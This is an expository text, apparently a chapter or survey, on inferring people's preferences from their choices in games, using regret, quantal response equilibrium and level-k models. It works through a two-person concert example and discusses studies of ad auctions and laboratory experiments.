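People can also become correlated by learning from experience, without any signal. Suppose that Ann looks back over T weeks and asks how much more she would have earned by always going to the same concert, with Bob's choices unchanged. This is her regret, which in general is

max over a′ of (1/T) Σ u_i(a′, a_−i^t) − (1/T) Σ u_i(a_i^t, a_−i^t),

where a_i^t is what player i did in week t and a_−i^t is what the others did.

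Simple rules such as Hedge can keep regret low. Hedge keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with these totals. With suitable settings, its average regret shrinks towards zero however the other players behave, so the person using it needs no theory about them.

If every player's regret is close to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions are close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before receiving a signal. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because averaging over weeks is the same as averaging over combinations of actions weighted by how often they occurred. The players' behaviour may still keep changing from week to week.

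Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium. If there were a third concert, C, Ann might wish she had gone there on the evenings when she chose A, without wishing she had gone there every week. With only two concerts the conditions are the same, because always going to A would have changed only the evenings when she chose B. Assuming Ann has no regret therefore gives the same range as before, 2 to 7 for the correlated record. If we allow her a regret of up to 0.05 per week, the range widens to between 1.75 and 8.

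Regret can be negative. If x is 3, Ann earned 0.95 per week in the correlated record, while always going to A or always going to B would have earned her 0.75. Her regret is −0.20 because her choices varied with Bob's.

### Advertisers' values from their bids

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) uses regret to infer what clicks are worth to advertisers on Bing. Advertisers bid for places beside the search results, and each pays only when someone clicks on its ad. A higher bid brings a better position and more clicks, but the clicks cost more. New ads and changing search habits make the market volatile, so it is hard to defend the assumption that everyone has settled into an equilibrium. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that advertisers understand the rules and learn well enough to keep their regret low.

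Suppose an advertiser's bids over a week brought 100 clicks for $200. By looking at everyone else's bids, the analyst can work out what any fixed bid would have achieved. Say that one higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $260. The 20 extra clicks would have cost $3 each, so an advertiser with no regret must value a click at no more than $3. Say also that one lower bid would have brought 80 clicks for $160. The advertiser paid $40 for the other 20 clicks, so a click must be worth at least $2. In general, if switching to a fixed bid would have changed the number of clicks by ΔP and the cost by ΔC, an advertiser with value v and regret of at most ε satisfies

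vΔP ≤ ΔC + ε.

Every alternative bid gives one such inequality, and together the inequalities confine v to an interval. Allowing a regret of $10 for the week would widen the interval from $2–$3 to $1.50–$3.50. If no value fits with zero regret, the analyst can look for the smallest ε that makes some value fit. Nekipelov and colleagues proved that estimating the whole set of pairs (v, ε) takes only slightly more data than estimating v under the assumption of Nash equilibrium.

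Their data came from nine advertisers in one industry over one week. The researchers chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software. Each account had many listings, each pairing an ad with a search term. For each listing, they picked the value that gave the smallest relative regret, which is the share of the best fixed bid's profit that the advertiser missed.

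That share was practically zero or negative for about 30% of the listings in an account and spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% for the rest. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values. Listings with higher regret had slightly lower bids relative to value, which Nekipelov and colleagues took as a sign that the advertisers were still experimenting.

The inferred values are plausible for the 30% of listings with almost no regret, but harder to trust for the rest. If a listing has a regret of 30% even under the most favourable value, the assumption of low regret fails for that listing and gives little reason to believe the value. The method also assumes that a click was worth the same all week.

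An analyst can make a stronger assumption by specifying the learning rule. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) assumes that advertisers use Hedge, simulates the bids that different distributions of values would produce, and searches for a distribution that reproduces the observed bids. The method works for any auction format, but the accuracy of the inferred values depends on whether bidders learn that way.

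### Weighting values by regret

For someone who needs a single number instead of an interval, a natural choice is the value with the lowest regret. For Ann, this gives the Nash answer again. In both records her regret is lowest at x = 3, where always going to A and always going to B would have earned her the same. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) notes that the lowest-regret value equals the Nash value in every game with two players and two actions each, though not in games generally.

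Their alternative takes account of how fast regret rises on either side of the lowest point. The quantal-regret estimate is an average of all the possible values, weighted by

e^(−λ · regret(x)).

A larger λ gives less weight to values that would imply high regret. As λ grows without limit, the estimate approaches the lowest-regret value. At λ = 0, it is the average of the values the analyst considered possible beforehand.

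For Ann's independent record, regret is 0.15(3 − x) when x is below 3 and 0.10(x − 3) when x is above 3. Regret rises faster as x moves below 3 than above it, so values above 3 get more weight. If x could be anything from 0 to 10 and λ is 20, the estimate is about 3.2. For the correlated record it is about 3.7, because regret rises very slowly as x increases beyond 3. Unlike the Nash calculation, this method uses Ann and Bob's tendency to go to the same place.

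The method can also estimate values where an equilibrium assumption gives no estimate. Suppose the same bidders compete repeatedly in first-price auctions and come to know each other's values. In equilibrium, the bidder with the highest value bids just above the second-highest value, so we can infer only that the winner's value is above the price. But when actual bids vary, the regret we calculate for that bidder still depends on the value we assume they have.

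The analyst has to choose λ, however. Nisan and Noti suggest setting it to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in payoff that players would care about, perhaps 3% of what is typically at stake. The weights have a Bayesian justification if sequences of actions become exponentially less likely as their regret increases and the normalising constant does not depend on the player's value. Nisan and Noti concede that this is not a realistic model. The main argument for the method is therefore how well it recovers known values in the laboratory.

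Every method that relies on low regret can fail when people are too sophisticated. Two firms may keep their prices high because each fears that cutting them would start a price war. Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so each firm appears to have missed an easy profit by not undercutting the other. An analyst who assumed low regret might conclude that the firms had little interest in extra sales.

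### Signals, habits and shared motives

The range from 2 to 7 depends on the assumption that Ann and Bob coordinated using information they were right to act on. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) tests an estimator of players' values in simulated traffic with and without a coordinating signal. In a two-player coordination game like Ann and Bob's, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of five basic ones. If x is 3, these are the three Nash equilibria (meeting at A, meeting at B and mixing), one equilibrium in which Ann never goes to A alone, and one in which she never goes to B alone. The estimator looks for the values and the mixture that make the observed actions most likely.

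When a signal told the simulated drivers whether to go or wait, this estimator predicted 86.4% of their actions correctly, compared with 41.8% for an older method that also assumed correlated equilibrium. Without a signal, neither method fitted the drivers' behaviour well. A model in which drivers respond imperfectly to each other's last action did better, predicting 72.6% of actions correctly. However, a method can predict actions accurately and still infer the wrong values. Ann's correlated record is equally likely under every x from 2 to 7, because for each value some mixture of the five equilibria reproduces the record exactly.

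The inference also depends on whether Ann and Bob see the same signal. If they see different signals, the whole range of x remains possible, but a public signal leaves only one value. Suppose they both read the same notice each week, and each knows exactly what the other has read. Given the notice, they must be playing one of the three Nash equilibria, and they miss each other only in weeks when they play the mixed one. In those weeks, Ann is alone at A 1.5x times as often as Bob is. In the correlated record she is alone there eight times as often (40% against 5%), so 1.5x = 8 and x is about 5.3.

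Ann and Bob might not be coordinating at all. Suppose that in the first half of the year Ann goes to A 80% of the time and Bob 50%, and in the second half Ann goes 40% of the time and Bob never does. They choose independently within each half. The averages for the whole year are still exactly the 20%, 40%, 5% and 35% in the correlated record, and the correlation arises only because both of them went to A less often in the second half.

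An analyst who assumed Nash equilibrium in the first half would infer that x = 1. No value of x would fit the second half, when Ann keeps going to A even though Bob is never there. Yet if x were 3, her regret for the whole year would still be −0.20. Regret is measured against the best single action for the entire period, which is an easy standard to meet when circumstances change.

Now suppose that the two kinds of week depend on the programme. In half the weeks a famous soloist plays at A, and Ann and Bob are both more likely to go there. They care only about the music and have no interest in meeting each other. The record is again the same, so an analyst who left out the soloist would wrongly conclude that Ann values meeting Bob at A between two and seven times as much as meeting him at B. A generalisation called Bayes correlated equilibrium allows for players who know things that the analyst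 can't see, but the analyst still has to describe what the players might care about.

Later work on Bing's auctions found evidence of a missing motive of this kind. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) used low regret to predict bids. Its predictions were about as good as those of standard forecasting methods in stable conditions, and significantly better when conditions changed. The results strongly suggested that advertisers care about both clicks and having people see their ads. Nekipelov and colleagues had assumed that only clicks matter. An analyst who makes that assumption will tend to overestimate what a click is worth, because advertisers are also paying for exposure.

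## Assuming quantal response equilibrium

Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium both assume that people take the best action available given what they know. An analyst can allow for mistakes by tolerating a little regret, but that doesn't specify which mistakes are likely. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) does, by assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*.

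The idea comes from psychology. When people judge which of two lights is brighter, they seldom go wrong if the difference is large, but if it is tiny they do little better than guess. QRE treats expected value like brightness, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) explain in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, so cheap mistakes are common and expensive ones rare. The usual version applies the logit rule to expected values:

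P_i(a) = e^(λu_i(a, s_−i)) / Σ e^(λu_i(a′, s_−i)).

Here u_i(a, s_−i) is player i's expected utility from action a, given how often the others actually take each of their actions, and the sum runs over all of player i's actions. The players are in a QRE if the formula holds for all of them at once. As the precision λ grows without limit, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

QRE therefore relaxes Nash equilibrium's assumption that players always choose optimally but keeps its assumption that their beliefs are correct, so players allow for each other's mistakes. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, the only Nash equilibrium is for both people to name 180, the lowest number allowed. But the best reply to someone who picks at random between 180 and 300 is about 290. People who expect others to err therefore have reason to name high numbers, which gives others more reason to do the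 same. Goeree and colleagues note that in some versions of the game, QRE predicts that almost all choices will be near the top of the range. An analyst who assumed QRE could explain most of the high numbers without supposing that people cared about anything but money.

### Ann's value at different precisions

Ann knows that Bob goes to A 25% of the time, so A is worth 0.25x to her and B is worth 0.75. Dividing her two logit probabilities and taking logarithms gives

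ln(0.6/0.4) = λ(0.25x − 0.75), and therefore x = 3 + 1.62/λ.

At a precision λ of 1, x is about 4.62. It falls to about 3.81 at λ = 2 and approaches the Nash answer of 3 as λ grows. Treating Ann as if she chose alone gave only 1.41 at λ = 1, because it ignored how rarely Bob is at A.

Unlike in the Nash calculation, the inferred x depends on Ann's own 60%. If she went to A only 40% of the time, x would be 3 − 1.62/λ, or about 1.38 when the precision λ is 1. This fits the experiments in which people respond to the size of their own payoffs even though Nash equilibrium predicts they won't.

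However, the analyst has one equation and two unknowns: how much Ann likes A and how carefully she chooses (λ). She may like A a great deal and choose carelessly, or like it moderately and choose with care. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) gives a formula that recovers one missing payoff in any game with two players and two actions each, but the formula also needs a value for λ. Noti used 1.05, the precision that best fitted a set of laboratory games whose payoffs were all known. The resulting estimates were more accurate than those from Nash equilibrium, but an analyst outside the laboratory has no such set of games.

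Borrowing a precision from another study also requires measuring payoffs in the same units. As *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out, multiplying every payoff by some number divides the fitted λ by that number. For example, a λ of 1 with payoffs in dollars becomes 0.01 with payoffs in cents.

Bob's recorded choices raise a different problem. When Ann goes to A 60% of the time, both concerts are worth 1.2 to him, so the logit rule implies that he goes to A half the time, whatever his precision. He actually goes there 25% of the time, which is possible for someone who always takes a best response, since they may split a tie in any proportion.

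How much this matters depends on how the analyst fits the model. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (2026) compares two approaches. In the first, the analyst uses the opponent's observed frequencies, as in the calculation for Ann, and never checks whether Bob is also following the rule. In the second, the analyst solves for the whole equilibrium and finds the values and precision that make everyone's behaviour most likely. If Ann and Bob share one precision, the second approach's fit to their record keeps improving as λ grows, so the estimate ends up at x = 3.

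The misfit could easily be due to chance. Suppose Ann's true frequency is 55%, which cannot be reliably distinguished from 60% with 100 weeks of data. Then A is worth 1.10 to Bob and B is worth 1.35, and his choosing A 25% of the time implies a precision of about 4.4. If Ann is equally precise, x is about 3.2. The analyst can infer Bob's precision from his choices because Bob's values are known. Using the same precision for Ann assumes that she chooses as carefully as he does and that one unit of her value is comparable to one of his. These assumptions are easier to defend when both are playing for money.

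### Separating value from precision

A better way to find Ann's precision is to watch her in more than one situation. If Bob goes to A with frequency q, then

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = λ[(x + 1)q − 1].

The right side is a straight line in q. It starts at −λ and has a slope of λ(x + 1), so two different values of q are enough to find both unknowns. Suppose that Bob's tastes change and he starts going to A half the time. Combinations of λ and x that fitted the original record equally well now lead to different predictions:

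| Precision λ | Value x that fits the original record | Ann's predicted frequency at A when Bob's is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.24 | 79% |
| 1 | 4.62 | 86% |
| 2 | 3.81 | 94% |
| No limit | 3 | 100% |

A payment of known size also identifies the precision, λ. Suppose meeting at B is worth $1 to Ann, and someone gives her an extra 50 cents every time she goes to A. If Bob still goes to A as often as before, her log odds of going to A rise by 0.5λ. A rise in her probability of going to A from 60% to 71% would imply a precision of 1, and a rise to 80% would imply a precision of 2.

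Both remedies assume that Ann's precision stays the same. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) cites several studies in which the errors that best explained people's behaviour changed as they gained experience. If x is 4.62 and practice raises Ann's precision from 1 to 2, she will go to A 69% of the time instead of 60%. An analyst who still assumed a precision of 1 would mistake her improvement at choosing for a greater fondness for A, and infer that x had risen to 6.24.

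Stakes can change precision as well. Goeree and colleagues remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They suggest a choice rule based on the ratio of expected values instead of the difference, so that errors grow with the stakes. Such a rule fitted better in experiments that raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred.

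### Errors that fit any behaviour

The logit rule follows from an assumption about errors. Suppose whenever Ann chooses, she adds a random error to the expected value of each concert and picks the concert with the higher total. If the errors are independent draws from the same extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), her choices follow the logit rule. Other distributions give other rules, and people seldom have a strong reason to prefer one distribution to another.

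Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors only have to average zero, QRE can fit any behaviour in any single game, provided that each action has some chance of occurring. It is enough to let the errors have different distributions for different actions, or to keep the distributions identical and let the errors depend on each other.

Ann's case shows how easy this is. Suppose she always judges B correctly, but her error about A is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1.5 with probability 0.4, which averages zero. If x is 0.5, A is worth 0.125 to her and B is worth 0.75. Yet 60% of the time she thinks A is worth 1.125 and goes there, and the rest of the time she goes to B. These errors make her go to A 60% of the time for every x between −1 and 9, and larger errors would widen the range. Similar errors can account for Bob's 25%.

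Experimenters know the payoffs, so for them the theorem is mainly a warning about testing. A good fit in one game is no evidence for QRE unless the assumptions about errors rule out some patterns of behaviour. The theorem is a bigger problem for inferring values, because if every payoff table is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, behaviour in one game contains no information about unknown payoffs. Haile and colleagues draw this conclusion, but add that it hardly matters to experimenters.

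Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) reply in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the critique is irrelevant in practice, because nearly all applications assume independent and identically distributed errors. Their 2005 paper has a more general answer. It proposes "regular" QRE, which leaves the shape of the errors open but requires choice probabilities to satisfy four conditions:

- every action has a positive probability;
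- probabilities change smoothly as expected values change;
- raising an action's expected value, with the others fixed, makes people choose it more often;
- people choose an action with a higher expected value more often than one with a lower expected value.

Goeree and colleagues calculated that, in one version of matching pennies, these conditions leave only a sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies consistent with a regular QRE. They also proved that, in a regular QRE, raising a player's prize for one outcome makes that player choose the corresponding action more often, as people do in experiments.

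For Ann, the last condition gives only a lower bound on x. She goes to A more often than B, so A must have the higher expected value. Hence 0.25x > 0.75, and x is above 3, the Nash answer. There is no upper limit, because however large x is, she might be imprecise enough to go to A only 60% of the time. The reply's conditions therefore make QRE falsifiable, but inferring a number such as 4.62 still requires assuming a particular error distribution and a precision, or observing more games.

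Even the last condition can fail. With three or more options, people may choose one whose worth is hard to judge more often than a better one whose worth is clear, because they sometimes greatly overestimate the first. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people do this. But *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) reports cases in which assuming independent, identically distributed errors led to predictions far from actual behaviour, and proposes an equilibrium that drops that assumption.

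### Tests across games

The alternative to restricting the errors within a game is to assume that they stay the same across games. Haile and colleagues showed that this makes QRE testable. For instance, if only one action becomes more valuable, people must choose it at least as often as before. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) applied such a test to a series of matching-pennies games. It rejected QRE for the pooled data, but for over half the players it could not reject the hypothesis that each chose better actions more often. *Quantal response equilibrium with a continuum of types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2025) developed tests for some games with private information.

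In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) go further and prove that, with enough variation, an analyst can recover both a player's values and the error distribution without assuming the shape of either. The method generalises the straight line for Ann. The analyst changes one player's prizes and watches how the other responds. The second player's payoffs haven't changed, so the difference in expected value between their two actions is linear in how often the first player chooses a given action. Plotting the second player's choices against that difference traces out the error distribution, and changing the second player's own prizes then reveals their values, with only the unit set by convention.

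Hoelzemann and colleagues had 100 people in Vienna each play 200 games of matching pennies, with prizes that changed from game to game. Under the usual assumptions that people value money in proportion to its amount and make logit errors, the test rejected quantal response for 70% of the participants. When the utility and error functions could take any shape and differ between people, it rejected quantal response for only 30%.

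In the estimates, small and very large errors were more common than the logit pattern predicts, and moderate errors were rarer. For the participants as a whole, the test rejected even the most flexible version of QRE, but that version achieved over 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing. QRE may therefore be a good approximation even when it is not exactly true.

The experiment also shows that a wrong assumption about errors can lead to wrong conclusions about values. When Hoelzemann and colleagues assumed logit errors, the data strongly favoured a model in which the value of money was not proportional to its amount. Once they allowed the errors to take any shape, that model fitted hardly better than a proportional one. An analyst who had kept the logit rule would have inferred unusual attitudes to money that only compensated for the wrong error distribution.

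### Payoffs in zero-sum games

Machine-learning researchers often derive the same logit formula in a different way. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player maximises expected value plus 1/η times the entropy of their own strategy, which rewards them for spreading out their choices. The solution is a logit QRE with precision η.

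Suppose the players have m and n actions. Comparing how often each player takes each action with how often they take their first one gives m + n − 2 equations, all linear in the unknown payoffs. But the payoff table has mn entries, so with five actions each there are 8 equations for 25 unknowns. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If θ is the list of weights, the equations take the form

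Mθ = r,

where M contains the differences in the average features of the actions, given the opponent's play, and r contains the logarithms of the frequency ratios, divided by η (with the signs reversed for the player who is trying to keep the payoff low). Liao and colleagues proved that the weights are unique if and only if M has rank d. That means the equations must include d that are independent of each other, so d can be at most m + n − 2.

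Suppose, for example, that player 1 wins a from player 2 if both show heads, wins b if both show tails, and otherwise wins nothing. This gives two equations in the two unknowns, a and b, and the rank condition holds exactly when the players show heads with different frequencies. If a is 2, b is 1 and η is 1, player 1 shows heads about 52% of the time and player 2 about 36%, and solving the equations recovers a = 2 and b = 1. But if a and b are equal, both players show heads half the time however large the prize is, so the analyst can infer that a = b but not how large they are.

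When the rank condition fails, infinitely many weights fit. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Liao and colleagues construct a set that approaches the set of all such weights as the number of observations grows. For applications that need a single answer, they choose the weights with the smallest overall size, which makes the estimate stable but gives no special reason to believe it is correct. When the rank condition holds, the squared error in the estimated payoff table shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations.

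These results don't resolve the trade-off between precision and value, because the method takes η as known. The method divides every number in r by η, so an analyst who assumes twice the true precision will infer payoffs half their true size. This error is harmless when comparing payoffs with each other, but it distorts comparisons with anything outside the game, such as the cost of changing its rules.

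### Mistakes or unseen tastes

So far the random part of Ann's choices has been an error. It could instead be something she cares about that the analyst can't see, such as the programme that evening or her mood. Haile and colleagues mention both readings, and *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) shows that they are mathematically equivalent. A QRE among people who make errors is also an equilibrium among people who always choose optimally but have small private tastes that vary from one occasion to the next.

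Both readings fit Ann's choices equally well, but they differ on what would be good for her. Suppose her precision is 1 and x is 4.62, so that A is worth about 1.16 to her on average and B is worth 0.75. If the noise is error, she loses about 0.41 every time she goes to B, which she does 40% of the time, so persuading her to go to A every week would make her better off by about 0.16 per week.

If the noise is taste, she goes to B in the weeks when she has a good reason to. Counting those reasons, the logit model puts her average value at

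ln(e^1.16 + e^0.75) ≈ 1.67

per week. Going to A every week would bring her only 1.16, so the same advice would make her worse off by about 0.51. (Both calculations assume that Bob still goes to A 25% of the time.) An analyst should therefore leave the noise out of Ann's inferred values if it is error and include it if it is taste.

Sometimes the circumstances make one reading much more plausible. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that participants tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more than it did. It is hard to believe they valued the top row for its own sake. Noise that fades with practice also looks more like error than taste, although tastes can become more stable too.

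Bob's case is less clear. If Ann's 60% is accurate and his precision is 1, he behaves as if B were worth about 1.10 more to him than the analyst thinks. He may go there out of habit, in which case the analyst shouldn't count the extra 1.10 among his values. But if B is closer to his home, the shorter journey is worth something to him, and the analyst has left it out of the table.

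## Assuming limited steps of reasoning (level-k)

QRE allows people to make mistakes but still assumes that they know how often the others will take each action. People playing a game for the first time seldom know this. Level-k models instead assume that each person reasons only a few steps about what the others will do.

A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and, in the usual version, picks at random. A level-1 player expects the others to be level 0 and responds to that, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In the traveler's dilemma, a level-1 player names about 290 and a level-2 player undercuts that by a dollar. It would take more than a hundred such steps to reach the Nash equilibrium of 180.

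*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compares several versions of level-k reasoning. In plain level-k, players above level 0 choose a best response, apart from occasional random errors. In quantal level-k, they follow the logit rule from QRE, but a level-k player calculates expected values as if the others behaved like level k−1 players.

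In cognitive hierarchy models, players above level 0 instead expect a mixture of all the levels below their own, in their true relative proportions. Researchers often assume that the share of people at level m follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ)τ^m/m!, so that a single number τ, the average number of steps, determines the whole distribution of levels. Quantal cognitive hierarchy combines these beliefs with the logit rule. In every version, people above level 0 believe that everyone else thinks less deeply than they do, so their beliefs are usually wrong.

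### Ann's value at different depths

Ann has had many weeks to learn where Bob goes, so level-k is a poor model of her. Suppose instead that the 60% and the 25% come from many pairs of strangers who each choose once, and let "Ann" and "Bob" stand for the people in each role.

With strict best responses, we can learn little about x from the record. A level-1 Bob goes to B, which is worth 1.5 to him on average, while A is worth 1. If x is above 1, a level-1 Ann goes to A, but a level-2 Ann goes to B because she expects Bob to be level 1. So the 60% could mean that 60% of the people in Ann's role are level 1 and 40% are level 2, whether x is 1.1 or 100. We learn only that x is above 1, since otherwise people in her role would go to A at most half the time.

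*S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) uses a similar game to show that level-k can fit any observed frequency if the analyst can freely choose the share of people at each level. Restricting the shares makes the model testable. For example, if the shares had to be the same in both roles, plain level-k without errors could not fit the percentages here. Exactly one of Ann and Bob goes to A at every level above 0, so the two percentages would have to add up to 100.

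The logit rule gives a definite value for each depth. A level-1 Ann expects Bob to choose at random, so A is worth x/2 to her and B is worth 1/2. With precision 1,

ln(0.6/0.4) = (x − 1)/2, and therefore x ≈ 1.81.

A level-2 Ann expects a level-1 Bob, who goes to A 38% of the time under the logit rule. Her equation is

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.378x − 0.622, and therefore x ≈ 2.72.

Assuming one more step of reasoning raises the inferred value by half, with the same record and the same precision. If she is a cognitive-hierarchy player who thinks Bob is equally likely to be level 0 or level 1, she expects him to be at A 44% of the time, and x is about 2.20.

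Deeper reasoning doesn't always move x in the same direction. For a level-3 Ann, x is 1.81 again. At that value, a level-1 Ann goes to A 60% of the time, which leaves a level-2 Bob indifferent. A level-3 Ann therefore again expects him to be at A half the time.

Estimating the precision from Bob, whose values are known, can make x depend even more on the assumed depth. If Bob is level 1, his 25% implies a precision of about 2.2. At that precision, x is 1.37 if Ann is level 1 and 3.74 if she is level 2.

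### What a level-0 player does

Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, report that estimates usually put most people at levels 1 and 2, so level-0 players exist mainly in other players' minds. They still consider the definition of level 0 key to what the model can explain, because every higher level's beliefs are built on it.

If a level-1 Ann with precision 1 thinks that a level-0 Bob goes to A with probability q, then x = 1.405/q − 1. Here are four ways she might imagine him:

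| Level-0 Bob | Chance that he goes to A | Inferred x |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to pick A because it comes first in the listings | 80% | 0.76 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 1.81 |
| Compares the best he could get at each concert, using the logit rule | 27% | 4.23 |
| Always goes to the concert he prefers | 0% | None |

In the last row no x fits, because Ann is sure she won't meet Bob at A and would go there only 27% of the time however much she wanted to meet him. Random choice is the standard assumption for abstract games with neutral labels, but real choices rarely have them, so the analyst usually has to guess what strikes people first.

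Some of the people in Ann's role may be level 0. If they choose at random, their choices don't depend on x. Chui (2023), in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, points out that assuming such players exist amounts to discarding their data. This assumption also changes what we infer from everyone else's choices. Suppose 32% of the people in Ann's role choose at random and the rest are level 1. The random choosers account for 16 of the 60 percentage points at A. The remaining 44 come from the other 68% of people, who therefore go to A about 65% of the time, and our estimate of x rises from 1.81 to 2.21.

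Level-0 players could instead consider their own payoffs without predicting what anyone will do. Chui lets them weigh an action's best and worst possible payoffs, how fair its outcomes could be, and how large the players' total payoff could be. Chui's estimates of known values improved with this richer level 0. If Ann looked only at the best outcomes, she would compare x with 1. That gives 1.41, the same answer as treating her as if she chose alone.

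### Overbidding without a taste for winning

In laboratory auctions, the experimenter tells each bidder what the object is worth to them. Bidders in first-price auctions still tend to bid more than they would in equilibrium if they cared only about expected money. Some researchers attribute this to risk aversion, others to a "joy of winning", meaning that bidders value winning itself. Crawford and Iriberri observe that these explanations assume bidders correctly predict each other's strategies. They instead explain the overbidding by assuming that bidders care only about expected money but can be wrong about each other's strategies.

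Suppose there are two bidders, and the chance that a bidder's value is below v dollars is √(v/100), so half of all values are below $25. In equilibrium everyone bids a third of their value. A level-1 bidder thinks the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, so she maximises (v − b)b and bids half her value. With a value of $60, she bids $30 instead of the equilibrium bid of $20.

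Suppose everyone bids this way and an analyst infers values by assuming equilibrium. With two bidders the formula is v = b + G(b)/g(b), and here G(b)/g(b) is 2b, so the $30 bid implies a value of $90. An analyst who knew the object was worth $60 to her might conclude that she would pay another $30 for the pleasure of winning, when in fact she is only mistaken about her rival.

Level-k reasoning doesn't explain overbidding when values are spread evenly, as they were in most of these experiments. With three bidders and values between $0 and $100, a level-1 bidder maximises (v − b)b² and so bids two-thirds of her value, as in equilibrium. Bidders at higher levels do the same.

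Crawford and Iriberri therefore turned to an experiment in which the possible values were slightly unevenly spaced, such as 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12. Level-k fitted the bids better than equilibrium or QRE did. However, this is a weak test, because a level-1 bidder who expects random bids departs from equilibrium only at the highest value in one of the two treatments.

The models differ more when the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows its exact value. Suppose four bidders each have an estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere within $10 of the true value, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Since the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most, a bidder with an estimate of $100 bids $95 in equilibrium. A level-1 bidder thinks the other bids are random, so she would learn nothing about the object's value from winning, and she bids $100. A level-2 bidder expects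 the others to bid their full estimates, so winning would suggest that she overestimated by even more than in equilibrium, and she bids $93.33.

Bidders may also overbid for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Crawford and Iriberri describe an experiment by Charness and Levin in which people faced a mathematically equivalent problem with a computer in place of the other player. Participants made the same mistake. This suggests that they had trouble working out what winning would imply, which would still be an error rather than a taste for winning.

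This problem doesn't arise in some auctions. If each bidder knows what the object is worth to them and the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid, whatever the others do. Every bidder above level 0 therefore bids their true value, and the analyst doesn't need to know how deeply anyone reasons.

### Predicting first encounters

Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published datasets, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested its predictions on the rest. Nash equilibrium predicted poorly. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one participant took. When they added random errors to Nash equilibrium, the best-fitting version still attributed well over half of all choices to those errors.

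QRE predicted better than plain level-k and cognitive hierarchy in some datasets and worse in others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k predicted best overall. This suggests that shallow reasoning and a tendency to avoid mistakes that greatly reduce payoff are separate features of people's choices, and that an analyst studying how people play a game for the first time should allow for both.

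Under quantal level-k, an estimated 32% of people in the pooled data were level 0, 42% were level 1 and 26% were level 2, whereas many studies assume that hardly anyone is level 0. The average depth of reasoning in the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model was between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the commonly recommended 1.5. Under plain level-k, any share of level-0 people from 1% to 42% was plausible, because their choices look just like random errors.

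The estimates also implied that level-2 players thought level-1 players were much less precise than they were. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that this partly reflects level-2 players allowing for some level-0 players too. Such beliefs would affect Ann's inferred value. If a level-2 Ann with precision 1 thought Bob's precision was only 0.3, she would expect him at A 46% of the time, and x would be about 2.04 instead of 2.72.

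*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger dataset. Over 4,600 people made 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions per player. They faced a new opponent each time and got no feedback between games. The paper scores each model by its "completeness", on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the choices.

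Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a level-1 model with logit noise and risk aversion scored 82%. With risk aversion included, level-2 scored 79% and QRE 78%, and both rose to 86% when the models allowed players to be wrong about how noisy their opponents were. QRE with that change no longer assumes correct beliefs, so the study is better evidence that people misjudge each other than that they reason to any particular depth.

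This near-tie is awkward for anyone who wants to infer values, because level-2 puts x at 2.72 and QRE puts it at 4.62.

Zhu and colleagues improved the predictions further by letting the noise vary from game to game, which raised level-2 to 96% and QRE to 95%. People chose less precisely in games that took more steps of reasoning to solve, and more precisely when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff. In games the researchers classed as more complex, people also took longer to choose and, in a follow-up experiment, were less sure of their choices. An analyst who assumes people are as precise as they were in an easier game may therefore infer the wrong values.

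### Asking people what they expect

Choices are only indirect evidence about beliefs. Goeree and García-Pola elicited beliefs directly by having 141 people play thirteen games with three actions each and rewarding them for accurately predicting their opponents' choices. Only 3.7% of the stated beliefs matched any level of the level-k model.

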